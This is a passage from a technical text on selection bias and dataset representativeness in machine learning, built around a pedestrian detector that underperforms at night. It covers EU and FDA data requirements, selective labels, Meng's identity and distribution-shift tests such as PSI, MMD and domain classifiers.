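A car meets these conditions in combination, and the share of driving in each condition doesn't determine how common each combination is. If 30% of driving happens at night and 20% in rain, rainy nights could make up anywhere from 0% to 20% of driving. The figure is 6% only if rain is equally likely by day and by night, so the team has to count each combination in the logs.

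It can't do this for every combination. Six conditions with four values each make 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, or cells, and a seventh would make 16,384. A sample of 10,000 frames averages 2.4 frames per cell across the 4,096 cells. Even if all the cells were equally common in deployment and the developers drew frames at random, each cell would have about a 9% chance of being empty, so roughly 360 would be empty. Real cells differ greatly in how common they are, which leaves more of them empty.

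In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) wanted a sample of census records that matched California's population in age, sex and race at once. To keep the groups from becoming too small, they used only three age bands, which made 54 groups when combined with two sexes and nine racial categories. They also report that other researchers could balance the people shown in ImageNet on only one attribute at a time, because the combined groups had too few images.

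Engineers can check pairs of conditions instead, as software testers do. Six conditions form 15 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, so there are 240 cells to fill instead of 4,096. Every frame counts towards 15 of them, so with 10,000 frames the average cell contains 625. Checking pairs will miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as a wet road at night with oncoming headlights. Engineers can add such triples by hand where they have a physical reason to expect a failure.

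### Operational design domains and intended-use populations

Two industries already write part of such a description. Makers of automated vehicles define an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they designed the system to work. It typically covers road types, region, speed range, weather and time of day. For example, an ODD might be motorways in one country, in daylight, at up to 90 km/h and without snow.

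An operational design domain (ODD) defines the conditions a system is meant to operate in, but not how often each one occurs. An ODD that allows night driving fits both a delivery fleet that seldom drives at night and private drivers who often do, so the developers still need driving logs.

A company can also change the limits. If it excluded night driving, the detector's expected miss rate would fall to 2%, provided the car kept the system off after dark. If the exclusion appeared only in the manual and 5% of use still took place at night, the rate would be 2.9%, because the deployment population includes everything customers do with the product, whether permitted or not.

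Makers of medical devices state what a device is for and which patients it is meant for. Those patients are called the intended-use population. For software that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays, they might be adults who arrive at an emergency department with a cough and a fever. Even a high score on children's X-rays would then provide little evidence that the software works for those adults.

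This statement also leaves out how common each kind of patient is. Two hospitals can both treat the intended patients and still differ widely in their patients' ages and illnesses. Kelly and colleagues, whom Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard quote, therefore suggest that each healthcare provider assemble its own local test set. A broad statement such as "adults in the United States" can also conceal how narrow the training data are. In a review of American studies that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite, 71% of the studies used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 states contributed no patients to any study.

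### Three meanings of "representative"

Once the team has described the population, it has to decide how the sample should relate to it. The usual answer is that the sample should be representative, but the word has several conflicting meanings. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller identified six in 1979, one of which was an unsupported claim that the data are good. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard looked for these meanings in 108 papers that presented new datasets at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine learning conference, and found the unsupported claim in 10 of them. Sixty-six papers cited the variety of their data, and only 15 cited a match with the population's proportions.

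Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard propose three measurable concepts to replace the single word "representative". A sample is a *reflection* of the population if it has the same proportions. It provides *coverage* if it includes every kind of case in the population, in any proportions. This is stricter than statistical coverage, because the finished sample must contain each kind of case. *Representatives* are typical examples that stand for their groups, such as an average patient for each age band. They help people understand a dataset but are a poor guide to failures, which tend to occur in untypical cases.

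Survey researchers often also require a sample to contain enough of each group to measure something about that group with a stated accuracy. For example, if each frame shows one pedestrian, about 400 frames are enough to estimate a miss rate of 20% to within 4 percentage points.

A sample can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Suppose that 70% of driving happens by day, 29.9% on nights without snow and 0.1% on snowy nights. Here are four possible samples of 10,000 frames:

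| Day | Night, no snow | Night, snow | Same proportions? | Every kind present? | At least 400 of each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 3,000 | 0 | Almost | No | No |
| 7,000 | 2,990 | 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 9,500 | 499 | 1 | No | Yes | No |
| 3,400 | 3,300 | 3,300 | No | Yes | Yes |

The sample in the first row matches the true proportions to within a tenth of a percentage point, but its developers would learn nothing from it about snowy nights. The sample in the third row includes every kind of case, but its only frame of a snowy night is almost useless.

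Data that match the proportions of conditions in deployment suit the average error, because that average weights each condition by how often it occurs. The average therefore changes little when a model fails in a rare but dangerous condition. If the detector missed every pedestrian on snowy nights, its overall miss rate would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, which could mean up to 1,000 more people missed per million pedestrians. A team needs enough cases of each rare but dangerous condition, which means collecting far more of them than their share of deployment would supply.

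The team can meet both aims if it knows each group's true share of the population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe a study of suicide attempts that used a survey designed to over-represent Black people, Hispanic people and young adults. The researchers then weighted the answers so that each group counted in proportion to its share of the US population. The detector's developers could likewise weight the three miss rates from the sample in the last row by the deployment shares.

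Choosing a training sample is more difficult, and Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard examined this choice using records of 195,665 employed Californians. They fitted a linear model to predict the logarithm of income from nine attributes, such as age, education and hours worked. Each training sample had 31,306 people. One kind of sample matched the proportions of the 54 groups, while another favoured unusual people, meaning those with few close neighbours in the data.

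Models trained on the proportional samples had a mean squared error of 0.79 on other Californians, compared with 0.83 for models trained on the broader samples. When Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard applied the models to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, those trained on the broader samples did better in 41 of the 50 places, and the average improvement was 4%. They found the same pattern when they trained models on data from Massachusetts.

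A proportional training sample is therefore better if the description of the deployment population is right, while a broader sample guards against the description being wrong. In California, the broader sample raised the error by about 5%. Another method of drawing a varied sample raised it by only 1%, so the increase depends on the method. It probably also depends on the model, and a more flexible model than this linear one might have a smaller increase.

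One measure of coverage that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest is Shannon entropy, −Σ s_i log s_i, where s_i is the share of the sample that belongs to group i. Entropy is highest when all the groups are the same size, but it can be high even when a group is missing. A sample divided evenly among three of four types of road has an entropy of 1.10, while one that includes all four in the proportions 97:1:1:1 has an entropy of only 0.17. A team that wants to find missing conditions should therefore count the groups with no examples. Comparing a sample's proportions with those of deployment requires other methods, such as statistical tests.

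### Legal requirements in the European Union

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for the data behind high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes certain biometric systems and safety components of some regulated products. Under paragraph 3, as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training, validation and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors", as well as complete enough for what the system is meant to do. As the sentence is punctuated, "to the best extent possible" does not soften the demand for representative data, though "sufficiently" does. The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups of people the provider intends the system to be used on.

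Paragraph 4 requires data sets to take account of what is particular to "the specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of the intended use, as far as the purpose requires. A provider can hardly show this without a written description of that setting. Paragraph 2 adds that data governance must cover the provider's assumptions about what the data represent and any gaps in the data that prevent compliance.

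Article 10 sets no minimum number of cases, and it doesn't specify whether "representative" means matching proportions or including every kind of case. Providers can combine data sets to meet the requirements, for example by adding a night-time collection to a daytime one. A planned European standard, prEN 18284, is supposed to define measures of representativeness. *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, still listed it as a project in August 2026. Providers also have an incentive to match their data to the setting. Under *Recital 122*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a provider that trains and tests a system on data reflecting its intended setting should be presumed to comply with the relevant data-governance measure.

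As of December 2026, Article 10 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I. The amendment left paragraphs 3 and 4 of Article 10 unchanged. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

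Whether Article 10 applies also depends on the kind of product. The EU's medical device laws are in Section A of Annex I, so Article 10 will apply to high-risk AI in those devices from August 2028, unless the European Commission limits it where the device laws already give equal or better protection. Article 10 does not apply directly to products in Section B, which now includes machinery. The EU plans to write corresponding requirements into the laws for those products instead. Section B also contains the EU's approval rules for motor vehicles, so a carmaker would have to check those rules for the requirements on a pedestrian detector.

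The July amendment also affects how providers can check their data. To find out whether a sample includes enough people of each ethnic group, a provider has to know who belongs to which group, and EU law restricts the use of such information. The new Article 4a allows it for detecting and correcting certain biases, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. The provider must delete the information once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first.

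### Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has addressed the subject mainly through recommendations. In 2021 it published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices with the Canadian and British regulators. One principle is that study participants and data sets should be representative of the intended patient population.

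The FDA's more detailed document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers the whole life of an AI-enabled device and what manufacturers should submit when they apply to sell one. The January 2025 version is a draft marked "Not for Implementation", and its recommendations are nonbinding. It includes an example model card, a short summary of a model in which a manufacturer can state the intended patients. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final, but it covers only plans in which manufacturers describe changes to a device's software before making them.

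## Finding out how the training sample was selected

The developers of the pedestrian detector know they have too few night frames because they sorted the frames by lighting. To find shortages they didn't think to check for, they have to trace the data from the camera to the final files and work out which cases entered or dropped out at each step.

### From the road to the training set

Suppose the company's records look like this:

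| Step | Day frames | Night frames | Night share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers drive | | | 30% |
| Camera cars record, mostly in office hours | 90,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| A filter deletes blurred and badly exposed frames | 85,500 | 6,000 | 6.6% |
| Annotators return frames that are too dark to mark | 85,500 | 4,500 | 5% |
| The team draws 10,000 frames at random | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |

The cars' schedule reduced the night share most. It cut the ratio of night to day frames by a factor of 3.9, compared with 1.6 for the filter and 1.3 for the annotators. But the filter and the annotators together removed 5,500 of the 10,000 night frames, the ones with the worst glare and the least light. A night miss rate measured on the remaining frames would therefore probably be too low. Driving more at night would not fix this if the same filter then deleted the same kind of frame.

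Mishra and Lone describe INTSD, the Indian traffic sign dataset on which detectors trained on daytime images did so badly, in enough detail to trace its selection in this way. Most of the images come from video at 30 frames per second. Mishra and Lone kept one frame per second, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and then looked for frames with traffic signs. At this step they discarded frames with too much glare or blur to show a sign, but deliberately kept milder cases.

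Keeping one video frame per second over-represents slow roads. A car moves about 8 metres between frames at 30 km/h and 25 metres at 90 km/h, so a sign legible from 50 metres away appears in about six frames on the slow road and two on the fast one.

The effect of discarding frames depends on how many were discarded, and Mishra and Lone don't give a count in their description of this step. A detector that finds 90% of the signs in the remaining frames and none in the discarded ones would find 88% of all signs if the discarded frames contained 2% of them, but only 63% if they contained 30%.

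Mishra and Lone's handling of another group of difficult cases is easier to check. They kept signs that were visible but too blurred, small or hidden to identify, and labelled them "unknown". These 1,773 signs form the third-largest class, and anyone who uses the dataset can count them or test a detector on them.

In medicine, people can be left out before any data are recorded. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* that people who face barriers to health care are missing from hospital records, and that poorer hospitals may be unable to pay for assembling a dataset. Dataset compilers sometimes delete patients who fit no standard category, such as those recorded as neither male nor female, or merge small groups into "other", so nobody can count those groups separately.

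Records from underserved groups are also more often incomplete, so the routine step of deleting rows with missing values can further reduce these groups' share of the data. If a group makes up 20% of patients and 25% of its records are incomplete, compared with 5% of everyone else's, deleting the incomplete rows reduces its share to 16.5%.

### What dataset documentation should record

A team that uses someone else's data can only trace these steps if the creators wrote them down. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. They wrote a long list of questions for dataset creators to answer. The answers that matter most for selection are:

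- the larger set from which the cases came, whether the sample represents it, and how the creators checked this
- the sampling rule, including the probabilities if they drew cases at random
- when they collected the data, and when the events in the data took place, since a recent download may consist of old news articles
- what equipment or procedure they used, and who did the collecting
- whether they removed any cases, and whether they kept the raw data

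Keeping the raw data would let the detector's developers count the deleted night frames or restore some of them. Gebru and colleagues advise creators to read the questions before collecting data, while they can still change their plans. They also warn that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains, so a careful user will compare the datasheet with the files. Counts for each step, split by condition as in the table above, make that comparison much easier.

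Many public datasets come without a description of how the sample was selected. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that only about 39% of the datasets it examined had a description of sampling, cleaning or labelling, and 19% gave the period of collection. The share giving the collection period ranged from 4% to 48% between repositories. The study attributes many of the higher figures to the repositories' forms, which prompt people for particular details.

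When the documentation is missing, a developer can sometimes work out part of how the data were collected from timestamps, GPS positions and camera identifiers. Alderman and colleagues recommend treating any remaining gap as a limitation of the dataset. For health data, they also want the documentation to describe the health system the records came from, including its funding and how accessible it is. Without this information, a user can't tell whether the patients include people who could not afford to pay.

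### Four kinds of selection

Whether a team can correct a biased sample depends on what determined a case's chance of entering it. Zadrozny's variable s equals 1 for cases that entered and 0 for the rest, and Zadrozny distinguishes four possibilities:

| Selection depends on | Example | What it distorts | What a correction requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither input nor label | Keeping every tenth frame of a shuffled collection | Nothing, though fewer cases remain | Nothing |
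| Input only | Recording mostly by day | How common each input is | Unlabelled inputs from deployment |
| Label only | Collecting equal numbers of ill and healthy patients | How common each label is, and therefore P(y \| x) | The frequency of each label in deployment |
| Input and label | Saving video when it rains or the driver brakes hard | The relation of label to input | The factors that controlled selection, recorded for omitted cases too |

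When selection depends on the **input only**, P(s = 1 | x, y) = P(s = 1 | x), so among cases with the same input, those in the sample have the same mix of labels as those outside it. A model can therefore learn the right relation, given enough data and a suitable method. Its test score will still be wrong, as the pedestrian detector's was, because the sample has the wrong mix of inputs. Zadrozny therefore argues that correcting the evaluation is more important than correcting the training.

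The correction weights each case by P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x), where s = 1 means the case was selected and x is its inputs. Zadrozny tested it on records of charity donors, keeping 30% of those in the lower income bands and 90% of those in the higher ones. Richer donors tended to give more, so the plain average of the selected donations was consistently too high. The weighted average centred on the true value of 15.62, with slightly more random variation. In practice, a team has to estimate the selection probabilities, which requires inputs from the whole population but no labels. The method also requires every kind of case in the population to have some chance of being selected.

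If selection depended on the **label only**, the cases within each label are still typical, so the sample accurately shows what share of ill patients the model detects and what share of healthy patients it clears. The model's predicted probabilities are wrong, but a team that knows how common the disease is can correct them. In the earlier X-ray example, half the hospital's patients were ill, and the odds of illness in a patient with the sign were 9 to 1. Multiplying these by the odds of illness in the screening programme, 1 to 19, gives odds of 9 to 19, or the 32% probability found before.

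Selection that depends on both the input and the label can create a relation between them that doesn't exist in the population. Suppose a company's cars save every short video clip in which the wipers are on or the driver brakes hard, and 5% of all other clips. Assume that drivers brake hard for every pedestrian and for nothing else, and that pedestrians are equally common in rain and in dry weather.

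| | All clips: pedestrian | All clips: none | Share with pedestrian | Saved clips: pedestrian | Saved clips: none | Share with pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 200 | 1,800 | 10% | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |
| Dry | 800 | 7,200 | 10% | 800 | 360 | 69% |

In the saved clips, a pedestrian seems to be seven times as likely in dry weather as in rain. A model trained on these clips could learn to treat an unclear shape in the rain as probably not a person.

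The company can correct the bias because it knows the rule and its cars log wiper use and braking for every clip, saved or not. It counts each clip saved without either trigger 20 times, so the 360 saved clips represent the original 7,200. If the cars had saved none of those clips, every dry clip in the data would contain a pedestrian, and weighting could not make up for the missing ones.

A team usually can't tell from the sample alone which kind of selection it has. Zadrozny considers selection on the input the most important kind in practice, and recommends including in x everything that influenced selection, to make this kind more plausible. For a model of a treatment's side effects, this means including whatever the doctors considered when they decided whom to treat, even if it has no direct effect on the outcome. The team can do this only if someone recorded those factors.

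### Selective labels

Sometimes a developer has the inputs for everyone but the labels for only some. A bank keeps the application forms of people it refuses, but it never finds out whether they would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, named this situation. Its main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of the same problem in laboratory testing, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation.

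The obvious approach is to leave out the refused applicants. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, had unusually good data for judging the effect of this, because the online lender Monedo had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random, including to people it would normally have refused. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of 39,579 borrowers whom Monedo had accepted in the normal way.

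Monedo had accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If the default rate among its accepted borrowers was always 39%, the overall rate of 66% implies that between 73% and 84% of refused applicants would have defaulted. A model built only from accepted borrowers' data is trained on few people like the refused applicants, but it will have to assess such people when they apply.

Kozodoi and colleagues also simulated a lender that approves applicants with a model, observes repayment only from those it accepts, and retrains the model as those records accumulate. When they tested the model on accepted borrowers, about 1.4% of the loans it rated safest went bad, compared with 21% on a representative sample of all applicants. The first figure was so low because an earlier version of the model had already rejected most of the people on whom it could have made a costly mistake. Training on accepted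 borrowers alone, rather than all applicants, also made the model worse, but only by about 6 percentage points. This supports Zadrozny's view that evaluation needs correcting more urgently than training.

Weighting the accepted cases can't solve the problem when some people are always refused. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, write that a model trained on observed outcomes estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means the decision-maker accepted the case. For people who are always refused, the model can only extrapolate from other people.

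De-Arteaga and colleagues studied calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and the researchers knew whether a child was later placed outside the home only for the investigated calls. They trained one model to predict placement and a second to predict the staff's decision, which was recorded for every call. The second model identified calls that staff were almost certain to dismiss. The first model predicted a low risk of placement for these calls, which matched the staff's decisions, but both the model and the staff could have been wrong.

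They then altered the data so that staff dismissed every case that was not very likely to be investigated, and every dismissal was correct. The placement model now failed to recognise many of the dismissed cases as safe, but a test on the investigated cases did not show this.

The task becomes harder still when decision-makers use information that isn't in the data. If a bank follows a formula based entirely on recorded details, selection depends only on the input. But if its staff also turn down applicants because of a court judgment that is missing from the data, two applicants with identical data can differ in both their chance of getting a loan and their chance of repaying it, so selection depends on the label as well. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, which makes it more likely that selection there depended only on the input. Selection can also come to depend on the label without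 any change in a lender's past decisions, for instance when a privacy law stops the lender from using a detail on which those decisions relied.

Even a perfect record of repayments would let a bank check only some of a new model's disagreements with its staff. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem as a consultant to a small-loans company. The company could use repayment records to check who was right when the model rejected someone a loan officer had accepted, but it had no such record when the model accepted someone the officer had refused. A bank that hopes to lend to more people therefore lacks evidence about the new borrowers.

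Outside information can fill part of this gap. Random approvals like Monedo's are the most direct source, though the lender bears the losses. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) instead uses differences between decision-makers, since a lenient loan officer may accept an applicant a strict one would refuse.

Doctors can rarely make treatment decisions at random. If they withdraw life support from a patient in a coma, nobody can learn whether that patient would have recovered, and recording the death as "no recovery" would make the doctors' forecast look correct whether or not it was. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates predictions for such patients separately, against experts' judgments of what would have happened. These judgments are imperfect, but leaving the patients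 out would limit the test to those whose treatment allowed the outcome to be observed.

### Meng's identity

Selection bias too weak to notice can still make a sample average badly wrong. Meng (2018) derived an exact formula for this error in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. The formula applies to a population of N cases, each with a value G, such as 1 for a person who plans to vote for a certain candidate and 0 for anyone else. R is 1 for the n recorded cases and 0 for the others, and f = n/N is the recorded fraction.

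The average of the recorded values is mean(RG) / mean(R), and mean(R) is f. Subtracting the population average gives

error = [mean(RG) − mean(R) · mean(G)] / f = Cov(R, G) / f.

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R, which is always 0 or 1, is √(f(1 − f)). Writing ρ for the correlation between R and G, and σ for the standard deviation of G, we get

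error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

The formula assumes only that the recorded values are accurate, so it holds however the cases were selected. The first factor measures data quality, the second data quantity, and the third how much the values vary.

Meng applied it to the 2016 US presidential election. Suppose that all the late polls together reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, and that half of all voters supported Donald Trump. Suppose also that 0.95% of his supporters answered, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. The correlation between answering and supporting Trump is then about −0.005, and the error is

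−0.005 × √99 × 0.5 ≈ −0.025.

The polls would put his support at 47.5% instead of 50%. That error of 2.5 percentage points equals the standard error of a random sample of 400 people (0.5/√400 = 0.025), so the 2.3 million answers are about as accurate as 400 random ones. An analyst who treated all 2.3 million as a random sample would report a margin of error below 0.07 percentage points.

The figure of −0.005 comes from Meng's comparison of a large online survey with the election results in each state. The correlations centred near that value for Trump's supporters and near zero for Hillary Clinton's. The usual 95% confidence intervals for Trump's share contained the true result in only three of 51 places: Vermont, Hawaii and Washington, D.C., all with small electorates. Measured in the standard errors of a random sample, the error equals ρ√(N − 1), where N is the number of voters, so the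 same correlation produces an error of about 18 standard errors in California, with 14 million voters, and about 6 in Oklahoma, with 1.4 million.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because R equals 1 for every case in it. Meng needed the election results to calculate it. A company can get similar information from a small random sample of deployment cases, or use an estimate from an earlier product whose true error it eventually learned.

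The identity also applies to a model's error rate on a test set, because that rate is an average. Let G equal 1 when the pedestrian detector misses a person and 0 when it finds them. The detector's test understated its true miss rate by 4.5 percentage points. If customers' cars pass a million pedestrians and the test contains 2,000 of them, a correlation of about −0.008 between G and inclusion in the test is enough to cause this error. A random sample of 34 pedestrians would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. A test of 200,000 pedestrians with the same bias would still be only about as accurate as that random sample.

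The correlation is specific to one value, so a test set that is poor for one model can be adequate for another, such as a detector that misses pedestrians equally often by day and by night.

The identity doesn't measure how well a model trained on biased data will predict individual cases, a harder problem that Meng left to a later paper. The 2.3 million poll answers could be worth more than 400 for training a model that predicts a person's vote from age, education and county. If willingness to answer depended only on those three inputs, the relation between them and the vote would be the same among people who answered as among people who didn't, and the model could learn it from all 2.3 million answers. But if Trump's supporters were less willing to answer than other people of the same age, education and county, the model would underestimate his support in every such group, however many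 answers it had.

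## Comparing the training sample with deployment data

Once a team has traced how its sample was selected, it knows where to suspect shortages. To measure them, it needs deployment data to compare with the sample. The comparison uses only the inputs, so this data can be a population statistic, such as the 30% night share, or a collection of unlabelled cases, such as frames from customers' cars.

### Tables of conditions and their combinations

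The simplest comparison is a table of counts. Suppose the pedestrian detector's developers sort their 10,000 training frames by light and rain, and that rain is equally common by day and by night in their customers' driving:

| Condition | Share of deployment | Frames expected at that share | Frames in the training sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, no rain | 56% | 5,600 | 7,500 |
| Day, rain | 14% | 1,400 | 2,000 |
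| Night, no rain | 24% | 2,400 | 500 |
| Night, rain | 6% | 600 | 0 |

Rain makes up 20% of both the sample and the deployment population, so the developers would see no problem in a table of weather alone. In the combined table, the row for rainy nights is empty. Even if they corrected the night share to 30% and kept the rain share at 20%, the sample could still have no frames of rainy nights. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) studied shift tests at the Turkish online retailer Trendyol. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, they warn that tests of one feature at a time are "strictly blind to changes in correlation structure".

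Such a table is worth reading row by row before summarising it in a single number, because a row with no training examples is a worse problem than a row with only a few.

### The population stability index

Banks compare many attributes of their borrowers at once and want one number for each. Most use the population stability index (PSI). If a_i is the share of category i in the training sample and b_i its share in deployment, then

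PSI = Σ_i (a_i − b_i) · ln(a_i / b_i).

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term is negative, and the index is zero only if all the shares agree. For the detector's night and day frames it is

(0.05 − 0.30) × ln(0.05 / 0.30) + (0.95 − 0.70) × ln(0.95 / 0.70) = 0.448 + 0.076 ≈ 0.52.

By custom, a value below 0.10 requires no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 means the population has changed enough to consider rebuilding the model. The detector's 0.52 is far above the upper threshold. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these thresholds to an example that Lewis, a writer on credit scoring, gave in 1994. They call the thresholds arbitrary because Lewis did not tie them to the sample size or to a defined amount of change.

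Sample size strongly affects the index. If the population has not changed and the reference shares are known, the average index is about (B − 1)/n for B categories and n cases. With ten categories and 50 cases that is 0.18, so chance alone usually puts the index in the range that calls for investigation. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, 24% of such samples exceeded 0.25 without any change in the population. With 500 cases and a real, moderate change (a true index of 0.10), only 0.03% of samples exceeded 0.25.

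The index also has a problem with missing categories. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that it is infinite if a category is present in one population and absent from the other. Some versions of the formula avoid this by skipping categories with no cases in the sample under test. If the detector's developers deleted all 500 night frames and used such a version, their index would fall from 0.52 to 0.11, even though the collection would be worse. For such cases, Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, favour the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which stays finite because it compares each population with the average of the two.

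Two alternatives to the stability index are easier to interpret. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest adding up the smaller of the two shares in each category. For the detector, this gives 0.70 + 0.05, so the sample and deployment data overlap by 75%. Potgieter and colleagues have the user choose δ, the largest acceptable change in any category's share. If no share changes by more than δ, a bank's overall default rate changes by at most δ times the sum of the categories' default rates. The same bound applies to miss rates, so if neither light condition's share is off by more than 5 percentage points, the detector's overall miss rate is off by at most 0.05 × (2% + 20%), or 1.1 percentage points. The stability index provides no such bound because it doesn't include error rates.

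### Turning images and text into features

A table can only contain conditions that somebody thought to name. To look for other differences, analysts compare the images or texts themselves. Raw pixels make a poor basis for this, since there are millions of them and moving the camera slightly changes nearly all of them. The usual procedure first reduces each case to a shorter list of numbers, called its features or embedding:

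1. Draw a random set of training cases and a random set of deployment cases, perhaps 1,000 of each.
2. Feed every case to an existing neural network and record the numbers in one of its last layers. For example, *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) represents each online comment by 768 numbers.
3. If the list is still long, shorten it. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by keeping the directions in which the cases vary most.
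4. Test whether the two sets of features could have come from the same distribution.

The fourth step is a two-sample test, and the two common ones for features are maximum mean discrepancy and the domain classifier.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, compare two distributions p and q by looking for a smooth function f whose average differs as much as possible between them. That largest difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

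MMD = sup_f ( E_p[f(x)] − E_q[f(y)] ).

Nobody has to search through the functions one by one. For the class of functions that Gretton and colleagues use, the square of the MMD depends only on a kernel k, which measures how similar two cases are:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are two independent training cases, and y and y′ are two independent deployment cases. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as the features become more different. If the two populations are the same, a training case is on average as similar to a deployment case as to another training case, so the three terms cancel and the MMD is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the feature distributions are identical. With some simpler kernels, it can also be zero for different distributions that have the same mean and variance.

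For the pedestrian detector, suppose light is the only feature compared, and let k be 1 when two frames have the same light and 0 otherwise. Two training frames have the same light with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, two deployment frames with probability 0.70² + 0.30² = 0.58, and one of each with probability 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.68. MMD² is therefore 0.905 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.68 = 0.125.

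Whether 0.125 is large depends on the kernel and on how much the estimate varies by chance, so analysts usually run a permutation test. They pool the two sets, shuffle the cases, divide them into two sets of the original sizes and calculate the MMD again. They repeat this perhaps 1,000 times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that gave an MMD at least as large as the original.

Shuffling treats the cases as independent, but frames from one trip resemble each other. The developers should therefore shuffle whole trips, or the test will raise too many false alarms. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, took this precaution with mammograms by keeping the four images of each examination together.

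The calculation compares every pair of cases, so ten times as many cases take a hundred times as long. Pullu and colleagues used a faster approximation on a Trendyol table of 137.5 million rows, to which they had added artificial changes. It detected 80.4% of the strong changes with a false alarm rate of 3.2%, but neither it nor the next best method was reliable when the changes affected fewer than 0.6% of rows. They also tried the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, on each column separately. It always raised an alarm, even when nothing had changed, because some columns resembled identification numbers and differed between any two parts of the table. Frame numbers and recording dates would cause the same false alarms in a driving dataset.

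### Domain classifiers

A domain classifier learns to tell training cases from deployment cases. The analyst labels every training case 0 and every deployment case 1, trains the classifier on half of the combined cases, and tests it on the other half. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the classifier can't do better than guessing.

One measure of how well the classifier separates training cases from deployment cases is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate. The AUC equals the probability that a random deployment case gets a higher score than a random training case, with ties counting as half. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that every classifier has an AUC of 0.5 if the two distributions are identical. A single classifier may also have an AUC of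 0.5 even when the distributions differ, because it was too simple or had too few cases to learn from.

Suppose the classifier for the detector's data uses only the night flag and gives night frames the higher score. A deployment frame then beats a training frame when it shows night and the training frame shows day, which has a probability of 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285. The frames tie with a probability of 0.68, so

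AUC = 0.285 + 0.68 / 2 = 0.625.

This AUC is much closer to guessing than to perfect separation, yet the same shift raises the miss rate from 2.9% to 7.4%. The AUC is low because most frames in both sets show daytime streets, and the classifier can't tell which set those frames come from. The additional misses come from the minority of frames that it can tell apart.

A high AUC can likewise be harmless. If the customers' cameras stored images in a slightly different file format, a domain classifier could reach an AUC of 1 by recognising the format, even if the detector worked equally well with both. The AUC measures how easily the classifier can separate the two sets, but the reason it can separate them matters more. Analysts can look for that reason by viewing the cases that the classifier most confidently assigns to deployment. For the detector, these would probably be images of dark streets.

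### Which tests detect which differences

In 2018 there was no established way to run such tests on images. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many combinations of features and tests on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They added noise to the test images, rotated them or removed much of one class, and counted how often each combination detected the change.

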